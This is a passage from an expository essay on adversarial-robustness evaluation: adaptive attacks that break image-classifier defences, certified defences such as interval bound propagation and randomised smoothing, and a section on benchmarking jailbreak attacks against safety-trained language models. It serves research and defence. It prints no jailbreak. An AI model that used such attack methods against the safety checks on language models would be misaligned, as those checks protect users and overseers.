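Hein's group has also built adaptive attacks. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined nine defences that clean up the image or adjust the network during classification. RobustBench's third condition excludes such defences. All nine were less robust than reported. One had a robustness of 3.7% instead of the reported 51.0%, and took 518 times as long to run as the undefended network. Four others made an already robust network slightly less robust.

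In one of those four cases, the original evaluation had used AutoAttack, but in a way that overstated the defence's robustness. The attack was run on the underlying network, and the resulting images were fed to the defended one. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, and the underlying network was robust, so most of the supposed attack images were unaltered. When Croce and colleagues repeated this procedure, they measured a robust accuracy of 60.9% for the defence. With images that Auto-PGD had actually altered, the figure was 52.2%, compared with 53.9% for the network with no added defence.

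By 2024 the two camps were writing together. Hein and Croce worked with Carlini, Tramèr and others on *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann et al., 2024). The defence takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several layers. AutoAttack put its robust accuracy at 61.8% on CIFAR-10. The team replaced the rule for combining predictions, which masked the gradients, with a simple average. They attacked this easier version, averaging over the random noise, and tried the resulting images on the real defence. Its robust accuracy fell to about 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 47.9% to about 14% on CIFAR-100. They tested only 100 images, but that can't account for gaps of this size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard tools such as AutoAttack are "not sufficient".

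The first version of their report had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, a co-author of the defence, found it. Empirical robustness is an upper bound on true robustness only if the attack obeys the threat model, so someone has to check the attack too.

AutoAttack's reliability therefore depends on the kind of defence. The leading CIFAR-100 network relies on adversarial training, and the best other attack on record lowers AutoAttack's estimate of its robust accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. But the estimate can be 50 points too high for a defence with an unfamiliar mechanism.

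Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, offer a way to spot a weak evaluation before anyone has found a better attack. They keep all of a network except its last layer. For each test image, they sample some points well inside the permitted range and others at its edge, then train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. This makes any point from the edge group an adversarial example. If the original attack finds an adversarial example for fewer than 95% of the images, the evaluation fails the test.

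Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed this test. One attack succeeded only 4% of the time because of a coding error. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected the error and added more steps, the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.2% to at most 1%. Parts of AutoAttack also failed the test on two defences, although they had been strong enough to reveal the weaknesses of both. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since two flawed evaluations passed. One of these had used a sound attack with the wrong labels, an error the test can't detect. The test would still have given a useful warning about Ensemble Everything Everywhere, whose original evaluation passed on only 60% of the images.

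### Whether 8/255 is the right question

Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues object to the threat model itself in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022). They report that simple detection programs and human observers can spot AutoAttack's 8/255 changes almost perfectly, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. They also doubt that results on small CIFAR-10 images carry over to larger photographs, where gradient-based changes seem even easier to detect.

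The first point is weaker than it looks, because an attacker who knows about a detector can try to evade it. Zimmermann and colleagues did this to a published detector and cut its robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. RobustBench's organisers call resistance to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good result does not guarantee safety in real use. The point about image size is harder to answer, because in 2021 the ranking for per-pixel changes had 63 entries for CIFAR-10, which has small images, and only six for ImageNet, which has larger ones.

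### Language models

Text has no agreed equivalent of the 8/255 limit on pixel changes in images. Jailbreaks are inputs that get a safety-trained language model to give harmful answers. Some researchers have measured how natural these inputs read, and others have measured how much computation or how many queries it took to find them, so their results can't be ranked against each other.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, including Hein and Geiping, propose common rules for comparing jailbreak attacks in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2025). They allow an input if its pairs of neighbouring tokens are not too rare in a trillion tokens of ordinary text and code, with the threshold set so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. They also count the computation each attack uses, and they adapt every attack to the rules before comparing them. The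 measure of rarity is the same for every language model, and anyone can look up which pair of tokens caused a rejection.

Under these rules, attacks on safety-trained models succeeded less often than earlier papers had reported. The rules exclude some inputs that those papers allowed, so the lower success rates don't show that the earlier measurements were wrong. The analogy with images is also incomplete. A change limited to 8/255 is so small that a picture of a cat still shows a cat, so the right answer is known in advance. With a jailbreak, researchers must judge whether the answer is harmful, and they usually use another language model to do it. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect judge would solve the whole problem.

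In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say they think robustness is harder to evaluate for language models than it was for image models. Many automated judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly without being effective. Companies change their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat a test. Automated attacks were better than people at finding the worst inputs for image models, but Rando and colleagues found that people are still better at this for language models, so a standard automated test would miss some of the worst cases. They grant that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see little improvement against the most determined attackers.

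In 2020, Carlini and Tramèr called for testing each defence with attacks designed specifically against it. With Rando and others, they now recommend that scientific work on language models focus on formal, well-defined sub-problems, citing limits on pixel changes as the example to follow. The rules of Boreiko and colleagues are an attempt to define such a sub-problem. Rando and colleagues add that even the pixel problem remains unsolved after a decade of work.

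## When a test is enough and when a proof is needed

In the 2019 interview, Hein wanted provable guarantees for neural networks in general. In CVPR Daily's paraphrase, he says that guarantees can have "several flavours" and that researchers must make sure their work does not harm society. A year later, Croce and Hein wrote that provable defences were "not yet competitive" with adversarial training. These remarks are compatible, because the first is about what safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars require, while the second is about how well the available methods performed. The 2020 comparison also covers only "datasets like CIFAR-10 with large perturbations".

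Hein had held the first view for some time. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017), Hein and Andriushchenko called guarantees "absolutely necessary" in systems such as autonomous cars and wanted more research on them, because the field was concentrating on new attacks. Three years later Hein co-published AutoAttack. In practice, it is hard to decide what to do when a proof is desirable but would reduce accuracy too much.

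### A ceiling and a floor

Suppose attacks on 1,000 test images give an upper bound of 55% on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound of 40%. For each of the 150 images that are neither broken nor certified, either an adversarial example exists that no attack has found, or none exists and the proof method is too crude to show it. A better attack that breaks 60 of them lowers the upper bound to 49%. A tighter proof that certifies another 50 raises the lower bound to 45%. Failed attacks never raise the lower bound, so a network without certificates has a guaranteed robust accuracy of zero.

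A network can be robust without anyone being able to prove it. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a classifier can also be easy to verify without being robust. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact distance from any input to the nearest change of decision, but that distance may be tiny.

### How to make a certificate

The 2017 guarantee compares the winning class's lead with the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink. If class c wins at input x, no change δ can alter the decision as long as

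‖δ‖_p ≤ max_{R>0} min { min_{j≠c} [f_c(x) − f_j(x)] / max_{y∈B(x,R)} ‖∇f_c(y) − ∇f_j(y)‖_q , R }

Here f_j is the score of class j, and B(x,R) is the ball of radius R around x. The exponent p determines how to measure the size of a change, and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p = 2, the size is the straight-line length of the change across all pixels.

Suppose the winning class leads its only rival by 6, and the lead shrinks by at most 4 per unit of distance within radius 1 of the image. Dividing 6 by 4 gives 1.5, but that rate holds only within radius 1, so the guarantee extends only that far. Within radius 2 the maximum rate is 5, which guarantees a radius of 1.2. Within radius 3 it is 8, which guarantees only 0.75. The best of the three guarantees is 1.2. Using the maximum rate near the image, rather than over the whole input space, made the guarantees up to eight times larger.

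Hein and Andriushchenko could compute these bounds only for kernel methods, an older type of classifier, and for networks with a single hidden layer. They called tight bounds for deep networks a major open problem. A simple approach is to bound how much each layer can magnify a change and multiply the results. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) put this product at roughly 10³⁰ to 10¹³⁰ for ordinary deep networks, which is so large that the certificate is useless. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed so that no layer can magnify a change. For these networks, the gap between the top two scores, divided by √2, is a valid certificate for p = 2 and can be computed from one ordinary run.

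Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each pixel value with a range and works out the range of every later value. If a unit computes 2a − b, and both a and b lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its output lies between 0.2 and 0.8. If the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no change within the pixel ranges can cause a misclassification. The method is fast, but its ranges can be too wide because it ignores how values depend on each other. If two units both output a, their difference is always zero, but IBP gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer, so designers have to train the network to keep the ranges narrow.

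Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a majority vote. A 2019 theorem by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues shows that if the winning class gets a share of at least p_A of the votes, with p_A above one half, no change shorter than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the result. The strength of the noise is σ, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and 99% of the vote, the radius is 1.16. Nobody can compute the vote share exactly, so researchers typically estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies and accept a 0.1% risk that the certificate is wrong.

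More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the image harder to recognise. In one of Voráček and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy with noise of σ = 0.25 was 83.6% at radius zero and 60.0% at radius 0.5. With σ = 1, it was 51.2% at radius zero and 11.2% at radius 2. The radii measure the Euclidean length of the whole change to an image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74, so a certified radius of 0.5 does not cover the usual per-pixel threat model.

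### What proof costs in accuracy

On handwritten digits, a network can be trained for provable robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, the MNIST network with the highest accuracy under attack was one that Huan Zhang and colleagues had trained for certificates. It classified 98.38% of unaltered images correctly. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96% and the proved lower bound was 93.32%, so no future attack within this threat model can lower the figure by more than 0.64 points. Madry's adversarially trained network, which was nearly as accurate on unaltered digits, fell to 88.50% under the same attack.

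Robustness is much harder to prove for photographs. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained certified networks partly to match the internal features of adversarially trained networks with the same architecture. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The proved figures come from the first 500 test images, with up to ten minutes of computation for each image.

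| Limit | Training | Unaltered images | After AutoAttack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.4 |
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2 |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.1 | 36.8 | 35.8 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0 |

So the 2020 conclusion still holds for this kind of network at 8/255, although the gap is much smaller at 2/255. De Palma notes that networks built to limit magnification do better at the larger limit. The zero in the last row means the verifier could not prove anything about the adversarially trained network. It is not evidence that adversarial examples exist for every image.

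Whether a guaranteed accuracy of about 36% under attack is worth losing 23 points of ordinary accuracy depends on how many images are attacked and how wrong AutoAttack's estimate could be. If an attacker alters half of all images, the certified network is right at least 45.5% of the time. The adversarially trained network gets 39.1 points from the unaltered half alone, so it does worse only if its true robust accuracy is below about 13%, which would mean AutoAttack had overestimated it by almost 30 points. AutoAttack has made errors that large on unfamiliar defences, but not on plain adversarial training, which has withstood years of attacks. If the attacker alters every image, an overestimate of six points is enough to make the certified network the better choice.

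The tested network is therefore usually the better choice for average accuracy. That won't satisfy a regulator who needs a guaranteed minimum, but a classifier that gets 45% of ordinary photographs wrong isn't fit for a car or a hospital either.

### Cheaper guarantees for foreign inputs

Proof has been much easier to obtain for Hein's first demand, low confidence on inputs outside the task. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein introduced a training method called GOOD in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). GOOD uses IBP to bound how far any class score can exceed any other within a small range around an image from outside the task, and trains the network to shrink that bound. If none of ten scores can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence can't exceed 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or 23%. For one picture of a chimpanzee, which is not a CIFAR-10 class, the method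 guaranteed a confidence below 22.7% for every change of up to 0.01 per pixel.

The results were best for a classifier of house numbers. It gave a genuine image higher confidence than a CIFAR-10 photograph in 99.7% of pairs. Even if an attacker changed every photograph by up to 0.03 per pixel, the share would provably stay at 98.1% or more. With outlier exposure, which has no such guarantee, the share fell from 100% to 62.5% under attack. GOOD's accuracy on house numbers was 96.3%, against 95.5% for ordinary training. The accuracy of a network with IBP certificates for the classifications themselves was 85.2%, even with a smaller limit of 0.01 on pixel changes.

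On CIFAR-10, GOOD matched the 90.1% accuracy of an ordinary network with the same design. But IBP had forced the researchers to use a fairly shallow design, and better ones reach about 95%. A year later the same three researchers wrote that the method "significantly limits accuracy". Their replacement, ProoD, appears in Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. It combines an unrestricted classifier with a small second network that estimates the probability p(in|x) that an image belongs to the task:

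p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) · p(in|x) + (1/K) · (1 − p(in|x))

This resembles the mixture in CCU, but a certified network replaces the density models that compared pixels. With K = 10 classes, if IBP bounds p(in|x) by 0.2 near a foreign image, the confidence there can't exceed 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 28%, whatever the classifier outputs. The small certified network only has to distinguish familiar images from foreign ones, so the proof stays simple and the classifier can have any architecture.

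The table compares CIFAR-10 classifiers, with house numbers as the foreign images and changes of up to 0.01 per pixel. The last three columns give the percentage of pairs in which the genuine image gets the higher confidence.

| Method | Accuracy | Foreign images unaltered | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0 | 93.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9 | 97.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
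| ACET | 93.4 | 99.3 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| GOOD | 87.4 | 90.8 | 76.8 | 43.4 |
| ProoD | 95.0 | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 |

ProoD keeps the full accuracy, and its guarantee is within a point of what attacks achieve. The guarantee is modest, since random guessing would score 50%. Operators also have to choose a threshold in practice. Meinke and colleagues concede that no method at the time, including theirs, could prove a useful limit on how many manipulated foreign images would pass a threshold that accepts 95% of genuine ones. ProoD also does not protect against attacks that alter genuine images.

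The ACET row is a good argument for proof. In the GOOD paper, ACET, Hein's earlier method, had scored 88.0% under attack on the same two datasets. The later test used a different network and different training images, and Meinke and colleagues found that ACET training sometimes produces almost no robustness. Attacks are also less trustworthy on foreign inputs than in ordinary classification, because these methods train a network to give the same answer all around a foreign image, which can cause gradient masking. Bitterwolf and colleagues designed attacks to deal with this, but warned that they might still have overestimated some methods. Proof is therefore more useful for foreign inputs, and its drawbacks there are fairly small.

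### When the certificate itself is wrong

A proof about a network assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Voráček and Hein showed that this can make randomised smoothing issue false certificates.

On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding noise of 0.0137 to a pixel value of 8.24 gives 8.25. Subtracting 8.24 and adding it back gives 8.25 again. If the pixel value is 0, the same noise gives 0.0137. Subtracting 8.24 then gives −8.23 after rounding, and adding it back gives 0.01 instead of 0.0137. The rounding leaves a trace of the original pixel value in the noisy one, and a classifier can detect it.

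Voráček and Hein built a classifier that does this for the value 210/255, or about 0.82. It answered "class 1" for almost every noisy copy of that value, so smoothing certified a radius of 1.26. Yet at 0, which is inside that radius, "class 1" got 46% of the vote and lost. The theorem relies on the noisy copies of two neighbouring inputs overlapping, but for an image with thousands of rounded pixel values, they may hardly overlap.

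Voráček and Hein extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two groups. Every image received a certificate of radius 3, although each had an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company could add such a component to a normal network and obtain excellent certificates on a test set it knew in advance. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected when they were being tested in a laboratory.

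Their repair rounds the noisy image to whole brightness steps before the network receives it. The program uses random whole numbers to draw these rounded values directly from a table of high-precision probabilities, so no trace of the original rounding remains. The faulty example then gets a radius of 0.6, safely below 0.82. If the program reuses the same noise for all images, the repair adds negligible time, taking 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.82. On ordinary networks the old and new certificates were almost identical, so the flaw gives no reason to think that honest published results were far off, but someone has to check the program as well as the theorem.

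### Whether certificates make a system secure

In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate shows that small changes to an image won't alter the classifier's decision, but that decision may already be wrong. A classifier that gives every image the same label would get a certificate for all of them. An adversarial example can also have a certificate, so a certificate does not reveal whether someone has tampered with an image. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and that operators who trust the word "guaranteed" may neglect other protections.

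The point about wrong decisions matters once the system is in use, but it does not affect certified accuracy on a test set, where researchers know the right labels and count only correct answers. Brau and colleagues, who favour certificates, agree that no current method comes close to certifying that an answer is correct.

The point about tampering is weaker if the attacker stays within the threat model. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5, and the image that arrives has a certificate of radius 0.5. The original must lie within that radius, so the network would have given it the same label. If a certified adversarial example did change a correct decision, the attacker must have moved the image farther than the certified radius. A real attacker can do that, or can rotate the picture slightly, which can change almost every pixel by more than the limit while a cat is still recognizable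 as a cat.
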